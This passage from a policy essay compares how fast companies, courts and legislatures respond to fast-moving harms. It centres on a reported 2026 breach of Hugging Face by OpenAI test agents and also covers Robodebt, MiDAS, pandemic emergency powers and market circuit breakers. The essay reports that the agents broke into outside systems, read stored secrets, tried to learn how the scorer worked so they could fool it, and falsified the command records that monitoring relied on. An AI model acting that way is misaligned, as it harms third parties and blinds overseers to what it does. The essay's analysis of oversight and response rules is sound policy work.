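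Hugging Face contained the attack by cutting off the agents, without needing to know their source. The slow attribution still mattered because OpenAI's tests ran for another six days, during which agents could attack other targets. In the hours between the alarm on 19 July and the first shutdowns, agents took control of a machine in OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other public services, but it had identified nothing there on the scale of the Hugging Face breach.

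Stopping a test took OpenAI hours, but it took nine days from attribution to make sure that no copy of the model was still running, even though the company ran the agents on its own machines. OpenAI reported that it had closed all workloads using the main model and related models by 23 July, and it stopped training and using the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version it had overlooked.

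The agents' motive took even longer to establish. Hugging Face initially believed they were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded in late August that they could already produce the answers and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. An engineer did not need to know the motive to decide whether to cut the connection, though a court deciding on damages might.

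### Warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour three times before the agents entered Hugging Face. Around 26 May, 46 days before the intrusion, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, 14 days before the intrusion, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were passing messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

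The third warning came on 5 July, when responders investigating an outage found that agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service. This time OpenAI took the service offline the same day, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its manufacturer. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

OpenAI has conceded that it could have reacted sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). Senator Hawley goes further and charges that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue (MeriTalk, *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, 2026). The decision of 27 June supports his charge. According to OpenAI, though, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the messages were, and neither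 company's timeline shows that anyone at OpenAI knew of the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July.

OpenAI needed no change in the law to stop its own test. It had detected a problem and had the authority to act, so the time was spent deciding what to do. A response class that stopped any test in which an agent reached the internet without permission would have applied from 26 May. That rule is easy to write in hindsight, and its value depends on how many harmless tests it would interrupt. But pausing an internal test inconveniences some researchers and no customers. A needless pause does so little harm that, under the formula for acting before a review, even a fairly weak alarm would justify pausing.

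OpenAI has since adopted something similar. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alarms summon someone at any hour. If response teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have to show that continuing was safe. The company is also building software to end a test when nobody answers an alarm.

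If both half-hours run in full, agents would take about 160 actions before the pause at July's average rate, or about 320 at the busiest day's rate. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That monitoring relies on records of what agents think and do. METR found that agents had worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they ran, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications of this kind. An agent that knew about the monitor might falsify more.

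In a post-mortem for corporate security chiefs, security specialists recommend naming a human owner for every agent and authorising someone in advance to shut it down, according to one author's summary on the website of SANS, a security training organisation. People at Hugging Face reviewed the post-mortem. The recommendation covers two parts of a response class, who may act and what they may do, but someone with that authority at OpenAI in June would still have needed a threshold for using it.

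### The official response

Government bodies knew about the breach early. Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the following week that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. The authorities' response is less clear. By the end of July the date of any report to the FBI was still unknown, and the bureau declined to comment when Forlini asked.

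Congress's public questions came later. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a letter on 9 September with 16 detailed questions and a request for documents by 1 October. That deadline fell 84 days after the first recorded action. Senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). A subcommittee can investigate and hold hearings, but it cannot order a company to switch off a model. California's lawsuit, which Blycha and colleagues date to 16 November, came 130 days after the first recorded action.

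Hawley wrote two weeks after METR published its findings and relied on them for the scale of the attack, which suggests that he was waiting for facts more than for legal power. His reliance on METR also shows how much an official inquiry may depend on the company under investigation. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July and worked with transcripts that the company supplied. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential material. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite investigators had influenced some choices in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

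A government could send its own investigators instead, but they might not be quicker. According to the technology outlet The Decoder, METR estimates that a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. Officials who want to act within days would have to rely on that first inquiry and correct their decision later.

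### Three other incidents

OpenAI was also involved in an incident at Medicare, a public health insurance programme. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June, before the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI learned of it only in August and the government only on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Anadolu Agency reported that this happened during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, at least three months before the disclosure. A May incident involving Google's Gemini was publicly confirmed in September, also at least three months later.

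| Incident | First action | Detection and attribution: developer knows | Notification: victim or government knows whose system it was | Public disclosure or confirmation | Official inquiry or hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July (day 11) | 20 July (day 11) | 21 July (day 12) | 9 September (day 62) |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | August (day 44 to 74) | 10 September (day 84) | – | 6 October (day 110) |
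| Anthropic's three breaches | April (earliest tests) | – | – | 30 July (day 91 to 120) | – |
| Gemini | May | – | – | September (day 93 to 152) | – |

Hugging Face had the shortest time to disclosure, but it was an unusually capable victim. It had its own AI-assisted detection and staff who could reconstruct thousands of actions. The attacker's owner also approached it for help with stolen credentials. A hospital or a small business would probably take longer to identify an intruder. The table omits incidents that nobody noticed, so the true delays could be much longer. But companies may publish the most alarming cases first, which would make a typical incident look worse than it is.

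Because the Hugging Face and Anthropic breaches came from tests, they are also weak evidence about agents that a criminal controls. OpenAI kept logs, wanted to stop its agents and could do so once it understood what they were doing. The agents were also fairly restrained. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that they had run every destructive command to the company's cloud service as a simulation. An attacker trying to destroy data could have done far more harm in the same 13 hours.

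Four incidents are too few to show how often such breaches happen or whether responses are improving. Even the cause of the best-documented one is disputed. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools objects to saying the agents acted on their own, since people at OpenAI chose to switch the safeguards off. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University considers the attack the most autonomous cyber operation by a language model so far. Both views can be right, because a person can create the conditions for an attack without choosing its target.

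### Whether more legal power would have saved time

Greater legal power would hardly have shortened the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face controlled its own network and OpenAI controlled the agents, so neither company needed a court's permission to act. Even a same-day restraining order would have come too late, because Hugging Face did not know until 20 July that it would need an order against OpenAI, and by then OpenAI had begun stopping the tests.

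US courts sometimes issue orders against unnamed defendants. In 2010 Microsoft obtained one to cut off domain names that controlled the Waledac botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The court could act on those specific domain names, but the agents in July used ordinary public services, with more than a hundred disposable addresses on one service alone. An order against these addresses would have needed updating for each new one.

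Law could have done more about disclosure. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the access between 10 and 40 days before the government did. A duty to notify the government within, say, 72 hours would have removed most of that delay without anyone having to settle who was to blame. If OpenAI had also been required to report the events of 5 July to other companies that its agents might reach, Hugging Face might have known whom to call on 13 July. The drawback is that such duties would produce many reports about incidents that came to nothing. The post-mortem leaves the question of disclosure deadlines open.

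Punishment is slower, and in this case it may also be harder to obtain. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released onto the early internet in November 1988 and that spread further than he intended. A grand jury indicted Morris almost nine months later, and a jury convicted him in January 1990. The appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove that he meant to access computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them. Intent to gain unauthorized access would still be difficult to prove against OpenAI, which had tried to keep its agents off the internet. A negligence claim would not require proof of that intent, and the warnings of May, June and July would be obvious evidence for it.

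## How long courts and legislatures took to check fast government action

Governments can also act faster than the people they harm can respond. A person whom a state agency accuses of fraud knows which agency to sue, so identifying who is responsible, which took eleven days in the Hugging Face breach, causes little delay. The delay comes from noticing the harm and getting a decision. Agencies in Australia and Michigan used computer systems to accuse benefit claimants for years before a court ruled against the agencies. But when the US government terminated thousands of foreign students' records in spring 2025, judges began ordering it to restore some of them within about two weeks of the terminations.

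None of these agencies used AI in the sense of a system that learns from data. The Australian system divided annual incomes, the Michigan one followed fixed rules, and the American officials searched a police database. The cases are evidence of how courts handle fast, large-scale decisions, whatever produces them. They are also well-known failures, so they reveal little about how often automation goes wrong.

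### Two systems that accused benefit claimants

Robodebt was a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the income welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records, often by spreading the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

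The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in this way from roughly 433,000 people, and The New Daily (2025) reports that the government collected at least A$751 million. Nobody knows how many of those people actually owed money. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2024), writes in its overview of the later royal commission's report that the method gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. The government eventually reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging.

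The Robodebt scheme stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019, eight days before the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared one woman's debt unlawful. The Conversation's *Timeline of the Robodebt scandal* dates the first class action to the same month. The government settled it a year later, agreeing to repay the A$751 million with A$112 million in interest. The royal commission published damning findings in July 2023, which led to an appeal and a second settlement in September 2025, ten years after the scheme began. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* puts that settlement at A$475 million. The claimants probably could not have won it without the commission's evidence about what officials had known.

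Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. MiDAS searched for discrepancies in people's records, sent those people multiple-choice questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud and began collecting money. No human took part in the fraud finding, according to a summary of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The system was simple automation built on logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules, though a Bloomberg Law headline later blamed "faulty AI". One rule treated failure to return the questionnaire as fraud.

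Michigan reversed about 70% of the unappealed MiDAS fraud findings it reviewed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 49,910 people. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that it had referred to an investigator. People often quote a higher error rate of 93%, which Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, takes from a newspaper report published in January 2017, before the state had finished checking its cases.

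Most of the people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received too much money, but without intending fraud. The percentages therefore measure false accusations of fraud, and a smaller share of people owed nothing. More than two in five findings were wrong even when an investigator was involved. That rate was lower than for the other cases, which suggests that human review helped, although the investigated cases may have differed from the start.

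The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Its director testified that it did so because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. A few weeks after the change, the U.S. Department of Labor warned her that an automated system may not make such findings, and she disputed the warning.

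Collection continued after the automatic findings stopped. A federal judge ordered the agency to stop collecting on 11 January 2017, 39 months after MiDAS started (Watson and Corrigan, 2017, *Judge orders Michigan to stop collections relating to alleged unemployment insurance fraud*). By August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for the damage the seizures caused, such as evictions and bankruptcies, took until January 2024, when a judge approved a $20 million settlement for more than 3,000 people.

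Grant Bauserman, the named plaintiff in the case behind that settlement, was among the luckier claimants. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told him on 3 December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. The agency declared its findings void on 30 September 2015, 301 days after accusing him and three weeks after he sued.

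### The student records of 2025

In spring 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) checked about 1.3 million student visa holders against a national crime database, according to Reason. At a hearing in *Patel v. Lyons* (2025), a government lawyer said that ICE passed the matches to the State Department, which asked ICE to end certain students' records in SEVIS, the government's database of foreign students, and that ICE did so. The judge described one email that listed the people and another that told staff to "get rid of them all".

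The computer matched names, and officials then made the decisions in bulk. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) puts the total at about 6,400 terminated records, or roughly one for every 200 people checked. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's. In most cases the only explanation was a code in the database, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), and some matches concerned incidents that had never led to a conviction. The main question in the lawsuits was whether a match was a lawful reason to end a record, and most judges thought it probably was not.

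The orders came quickly. By 15 April, a judge had ordered the government to restore two students' status (*Roe v. Noem*, U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, 2025). On 18 April, a judge in Georgia did the same for more than 130 students and backdated their status to 31 March, according to the law firm Fredrikson. In western Michigan, students who sued on 14 April won a restraining order ten days later (*B.K. v. Noem*, Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse).

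On 25 April the government restored the records en masse, including those of students who had not sued. A lawyer for some of the students complained that it took "losing 50 times". He also pointed out that restoring the records did not give back the jobs or visas some students had already lost. The students in western Michigan waited ten days for their order, which is fast for a court. At their average pace, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would take about 39,000 actions in ten days.

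| | Robodebt | MiDAS | US student records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2015 | October 2013 | About the end of March 2025 |
| What the computer did | Averaged incomes and calculated debts | Found fraud by fixed rules and started collection | Matched names against a crime database |
| People affected | About 433,000 | About 50,000 | About 6,400 |
| Known errors | Unlawful method; true error rate unknown | 85% of computer-only findings reversed | No figure |
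| Court order | November 2019 (about 4 years) | January 2017 (39 months) | By 15 April 2025 (about 2 weeks) |
| End of the practice | November 2019 (about 4 years) | August 2015 (22 months) | 25 April 2025 (under 4 weeks) |
| Compensation | Settlements in November 2020 and September 2025 | Refunds from 2015; settlement approved January 2024 | None in these orders |

### Why some judges acted in days and others took years

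The students found out almost at once. Universities work with SEVIS every day and could see the records change, and the same few codes on thousands of records showed that a single policy was behind the changes. MiDAS sent its questionnaires to claimants' online accounts, which many people no longer opened because they no longer received benefits. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the *Bauserman* case, wrote to the agency in April 2015, nine months after it had found him ineligible, to explain that he had missed its notices for this reason. Even people who read the notices could not tell that thousands of others had received the same accusation.

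The students also asked for a remedy that judges can grant quickly, a temporary restraining order. To get one, they had to show that they would probably win their case and that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair. The government argued that ending a record did not end a student's legal status, but an interrupted degree or a threat of deportation is easy to recognise as such a harm. A seized tax refund is harder to present as an emergency, since the state can pay it back. Bauserman wanted damages, and Michigan's courts had never settled whether citizens could claim them from the state for this kind of constitutional violation. The state supreme court decided in July 2022, by four votes to three, that they could. Comparing his case with the students' therefore exaggerates the difference in speed between the courts.

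Disputes over who could sue caused some of the delay. A plaintiff needs standing, which means a personal injury that the court can remedy. In Australia, the government cancelled the debt of the first woman to bring a test case in 2019. This left her little to litigate, and the court made its declaration in a second woman's case. A government can use this tactic to keep a scheme running while it gives up individual cases. In Michigan, the contractors that had helped build MiDAS argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no injury. The federal court did not reject this argument until December 2020, more than three years into the case.

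Deadlines excluded many others. A Michigan claimant had to give notice of a claim within six months, so someone unaware of an automated decision for that long could lose the right to challenge it. An appeals court counted the six months from the date of the accusation and threw out the whole *Bauserman* case in 2017. The state supreme court revived the case in 2019 by counting from the date when the agency first took money, but one of the three named plaintiffs was still too late. For the same reason, as Michigan Public (2022) reported, people whose money the state first took before a cut-off date got nothing from the $20 million.

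The remaining obstacle was getting class relief, which lets a court decide for everyone in the same position. In December 2020, a federal judge refused to certify a class in the *Cahoo* litigation, leaving a handful of individual claims. The appeals court had ruled in 2019 that any reasonable official would have known it was unlawful to cut off benefits without notice or a hearing, even when a computer did it. But by the 2023 decision in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, evidence had shown that the four remaining plaintiffs lost money only months or years after their notices. The court found no precedent that clearly covered their situation, so the two remaining supervisors were immune from paying damages.

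That rule could matter for AI, because the first officials to use a new system in a new way are the least likely to face a precedent against them. Court orders that protect whole groups are also less certain than in spring 2025. In May, a California judge barred the government from ending student records nationwide. A month later, in *Trump v. CASA*, the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to protect people who are not parties to a case. Lawyers who want quick protection for thousands of people now usually need a class action.

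Michigan could have decided in advance when to suspend MiDAS, for example by setting a minimum share of appealed fraud findings that judges had to uphold. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that a state audit found judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings. But people with a good case are more likely to appeal, and appeals were slow, with a backlog of more than 26,000 cases by April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016).

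Random checks would have exposed the problem faster. If 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a clerk who properly investigated 20 of them, chosen at random, in the first month would have found about 17 mistakes on average. A rule that suspended automatic findings after more than five mistakes in 20 would almost certainly have stopped MiDAS in 2013. The rule would have taken little work to apply, and if a suspension had proved needless, staff would only have had to decide cases by hand for a while.

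### Emergency powers during the pandemic

The judge who protected students nationwide saw "no countervailing safety or security concerns". In an emergency the government will always claim such concerns, and judges are less willing to block its actions before examining the law. Litigation over pandemic orders is therefore a better guide to how courts might treat an emergency shutdown of AI systems.

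Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, declared an emergency on 10 March 2020, one day before the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. Within two weeks she had banned non-essential medical procedures and ordered residents to stay at home. She relied on two laws. A 1976 act required her to end a declaration after 28 days unless the legislature extended it, while a 1945 act let her powers last until she declared the emergency over.

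Whitmer asked the legislature for 70 more days, but it extended the emergency only to 30 April. On that day she ended the emergency under the 1976 act and immediately redeclared it. She also kept it in force under the 1945 act, on which she based more than 100 further orders, according to *In Fractured Opinion, Michigan Supreme Court Strikes Down Governor's Emergency Authority* by Chichester, Giffen and colleagues.

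The Michigan Supreme Court decided *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* on 2 October 2020, 155 days after the extension ran out. All seven justices agreed that Whitmer could not avoid the legislature's deadline by declaring the same emergency again. Four also struck down the 1945 act. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the broader a delegated power is and the longer it can last, the more precise its limits must be. The act covered almost any subject for an indefinite time, and its main limits were that orders be "reasonable" and "necessary". The three dissenters thought those words were as precise as an emergency law could be.

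The plaintiffs were medical clinics and a patient who had missed a knee operation scheduled for March, about six months before the ruling. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the court then refused Whitmer's request to keep her orders in force until 30 October for an orderly transition. But many restrictions barely lapsed because the state's health department reissued them under a public health law within days, so the ruling affected which law officials used more than what people could do that autumn.

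A response class for AI would be more likely to survive Markman's test than a general emergency law, because it names a threshold, a limited measure and an end date. If a statute left these out, a court could strike down the power while officials were using it, and they would have to find another legal basis in the middle of the crisis. Federal courts have been more tolerant of vague delegations than Michigan's, so the same omissions would be less risky in a federal statute.

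Pennsylvania changed what happens to an emergency declaration when the legislature does nothing. The governor could previously declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it without the legislature's approval. In 2020 the legislature voted to end the pandemic emergency, but the state supreme court held that the governor could veto that vote, so legislators needed two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In May 2021 voters amended the constitution so that a declaration ends after 21 days unless a majority in each chamber votes to extend it.

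A sunset clause that the governor can renew alone does little more than require another signature. Requiring the legislature to ratify extensions is a stronger check because it takes the decision away from the official who holds the power. Ackerman's proposal for terrorism emergencies would do this by requiring rising legislative majorities. Ratification can still fail if the legislature approves every extension without looking at the evidence, or rejects one for partisan reasons during a real danger.

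### The Cato Institute's proposals for AI emergencies

In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed that states set limits on emergency powers over AI before anyone uses them. It argues that many state laws define an emergency as almost any man-made threat to life or property, and that a governor could use these laws to suspend statutes, restrict movement or commandeer property because of fears about AI. The pandemic reforms of emergency powers came after governors had used them, and in Cato's view this timing made the reforms reactive and needlessly partisan.

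Cato would first require an objective trigger for declaring an emergency. The declaration might have to rest on findings by a technical body independent of the AI company involved, for instance that AI had disrupted the power grid. Public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a company's internal warning that nobody independent had examined. The declaration would lapse within a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature ratified it, and each renewal would need another vote and new evidence. Legislatures would also list the emergency tools a governor may use against AI, leaving out the most sweeping ones.

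One objection to these reforms is that an emergency needs speed, which Posner and Vermeule see as the executive's advantage. Cato replies that none of its reforms stops a governor from acting in the first hours. That is true of ratification and expiry, which apply only after the governor has acted, but doubtful for the trigger, because making a finding before the declaration uses up those hours.

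In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held most of the evidence when it stopped its tests. METR's independent findings appeared more than five weeks later. A governor who had to wait for independent findings could not have acted in July, even though OpenAI's information turned out to be largely right. Engineers can confirm a power cut in minutes, but they may need days to establish that AI caused it.

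A state could keep Cato's trigger and still act in the first hours by splitting the trigger in two. A company's warning, or a visible failure such as a power cut, would allow a reversible measure that does little harm, such as suspending the agents' network access, for perhaps 72 hours. Officials could extend it or take more drastic action only after an independent finding. Cato does not propose this, and it would weaken the protection against a governor who acts on a rumour, though only for three days.

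The time limits can make early action easier to justify. A mistaken shutdown that nobody corrects ends sooner, which lowers C, the cost of a needless intervention, in the formula C/(C + L) for acting before a review. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown costs $2 million a day and waiting would allow $96 million of harm (L). With a 14-day limit, C is $28 million and officials should act if the alarm is at least 23% likely to be true. With a three-day limit, that threshold falls to 6%. If the shutdown could last 155 days, as long as Whitmer's orders continued without the legislature's consent, the threshold would be 76%. Opponents of emergency power and advocates of fast action therefore both have reason to want short limits.

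Fourteen days is still a long time for a company that a governor has shut down by mistake. The student cases suggest that judges can sometimes act within that period, and a statute could make this more reliable by setting a deadline for appeals, as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act does. Legislatures might struggle to meet the limit. Congress took longer than that to pass even the 2008 bank rescue, although voting to extend an existing order is much simpler than writing a law. Several state legislatures, including Texas's, hold regular sessions only every second year, so between sessions the governor would have to call a special session or the declaration would lapse without a vote.

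Cato's list of permitted tools could also limit what officials can do in the first hours. Excluding the power to suspend unrelated statutes matters little, since that power seems unlikely to help stop an agent. Excluding the power to commandeer property could matter if a company refused to switch off its machines, or if its staff had lost control of them. Legislators could instead allow officials to disconnect named equipment for a few days without taking ownership. Even then, a governor's order would generally apply only to machines inside the state, and an agent that causes damage in Michigan may be running in a data centre in Virginia.

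## Automatic triggers in stock markets, banking and power grids

Under Cato's proposals, a governor could not declare an AI emergency until somebody had made a finding. Stock exchanges and power grids have removed that step from some of their emergency measures. Software compares a number with a threshold and acts at once, sometimes within a fraction of a second. In American banking, people still impose the measures, but the law requires them to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. All three fields have used such triggers for decades. Some triggers have worked, some have failed to fire, and at least one probably made matters worse.

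### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly, in what is now called the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traces much of the fall to one mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

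High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and passed them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but buyers were disappearing even as volume rose. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting on the exchange had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

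At that second, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Terrence Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, told senators that the price had just dropped 12.75 points, or a little over 1%, in about half a second. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to rise. A single event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but prices rose while the original seller was still in the market. The mutual fund's program had sold less than half of its contracts by then and kept selling until about 2:51. An advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

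The pause applied only to futures. In the stock market, many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their own systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. This made sense for each firm, because its staff could then check whether the prices were real. But so many firms stopped or cut back at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few traded for a penny and others for $100,000, which were placeholder prices that nobody expected to trade at. AI companies that used similar monitors with similar thresholds could create the same problem if, within the same minute, they suspended many agents that other systems depend on.

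After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m. Two weeks later, at a hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations arbitrary and a bailout for careless sellers. The exchanges could still undo much of the damage, but a company cannot do the same after its AI agent has copied someone's confidential data.

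US exchanges also had a rule for halting the whole stock market, but it wasn't triggered that day. It required the Dow Jones Industrial Average to fall 10%, and the index was down about 9% at its lowest. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

### Knight Capital's missing trigger

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a software error sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. Old code on that server did not register when customer orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders to the market. It produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

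Knight had most of the information it needed. Beginning at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate of accumulation the account would have exceeded its limit within a second. No software stopped orders when the account passed the limit. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them.

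Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions soon after the opening, and technicians tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old code there as well. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's staff also kept a system running on 27 June 2026, when they let a test continue after tracing an alarm to it. A fixed rule would have been especially useful at Knight, because staff could have disconnected the server without understanding the fault.

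Since 2011 the SEC had already required brokers to have controls that blocked orders above preset limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that it complied, without considering what would happen if the order router failed. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk mistakenly used test data, but it fixed only that particular problem.

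Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty more than 14 months after the error, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the error and still did not build the control, so the threat of punishment might not have changed its behaviour. An inspector who tested whether the limit stopped orders could have found the problem.

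### Halting the whole stock market

The US exchanges created market-wide trading halts, called circuit breakers, after the Dow fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that markets under enough stress stop working anyway, and that planned halts were better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes how the exchanges have since changed the thresholds three times.

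| Thresholds from | First halt | Later halts | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow falls 250 points (12% at the time) | 400 points (19%) | Crash of October 1987 |
| 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) | Old thresholds had become too small |
| 1998 | Dow falls 10% | 20% and 30% | Halts on 27 October 1997 |
| 2012 | S&P 500 falls 7% | 13% and 20% | Flash Crash |

The exchanges first set the thresholds for halting trading in points, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger a halt. By January 1997 the 250-point threshold was less than 4% of the Dow. Even the new threshold of 350 points was only 4.5% when trading first stopped that October, and the SEC's staff found that the market had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Computing-power thresholds for AI models have also gone out of date, but by becoming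 too lenient.

Under the current rule, a computer receives the value of the S&P 500 every second. If the index falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time stops it for the rest of the day. No official has to approve the halt.

The 7% halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. All of the more than 9,000 listed securities stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 company's shares were trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. The futures exchange, CME, halted trading by hand. Its staff were already on a conference call with the New York Stock Exchange, but they still needed about a minute each time, and traders bought and sold roughly 4,400 contracts in those minutes.

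The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. After each one, second-to-second price changes were about as large as on other turbulent days that spring. The evidence is modest, because nobody can observe the same days without halts and the exchanges were assessing their own rule, with trading firms as advisers. The halts gave traders time to think, but on all four days the index fell further after trading resumed, and on 16 March it was down 12.2% at its lowest point.

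The rule formally remained a pilot for ten years. When the exchanges asked to make it permanent, the SEC (2022) questioned their plan because it included tests but no continuing assessment of the design. The exchanges then agreed to the SEC's final terms, which require them to analyse every future halt and recommend any changes.

### China's four-day experiment and the magnet effect

A trader who expects a halt may sell beforehand to avoid being locked in. The sale pushes prices closer to the threshold, which gives other traders a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. If h is the probability that a halt will come before the trader can sell, D the cost of being locked in and s the extra cost of selling immediately, the trader gains by selling early when

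h × D > s.

In a hypothetical example, selling shares immediately in a falling market costs an investor $50 more than waiting. If a halt for the rest of the day would cost $300, the investor should sell once the chance of a halt exceeds one in six. If a 15-minute halt would cost only $20, selling early to avoid it is never worthwhile. Long halts should therefore cause more of a rush to sell beforehand than short ones.

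China introduced circuit breakers at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% stopped it for the rest of the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%. When trading resumed, it reached the 7% limit within seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday 7 January the breakers closed the market even sooner, after only 14 minutes of trading, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016). BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) reports that the regulator suspended the system that evening, having concluded that it had amplified volatility.

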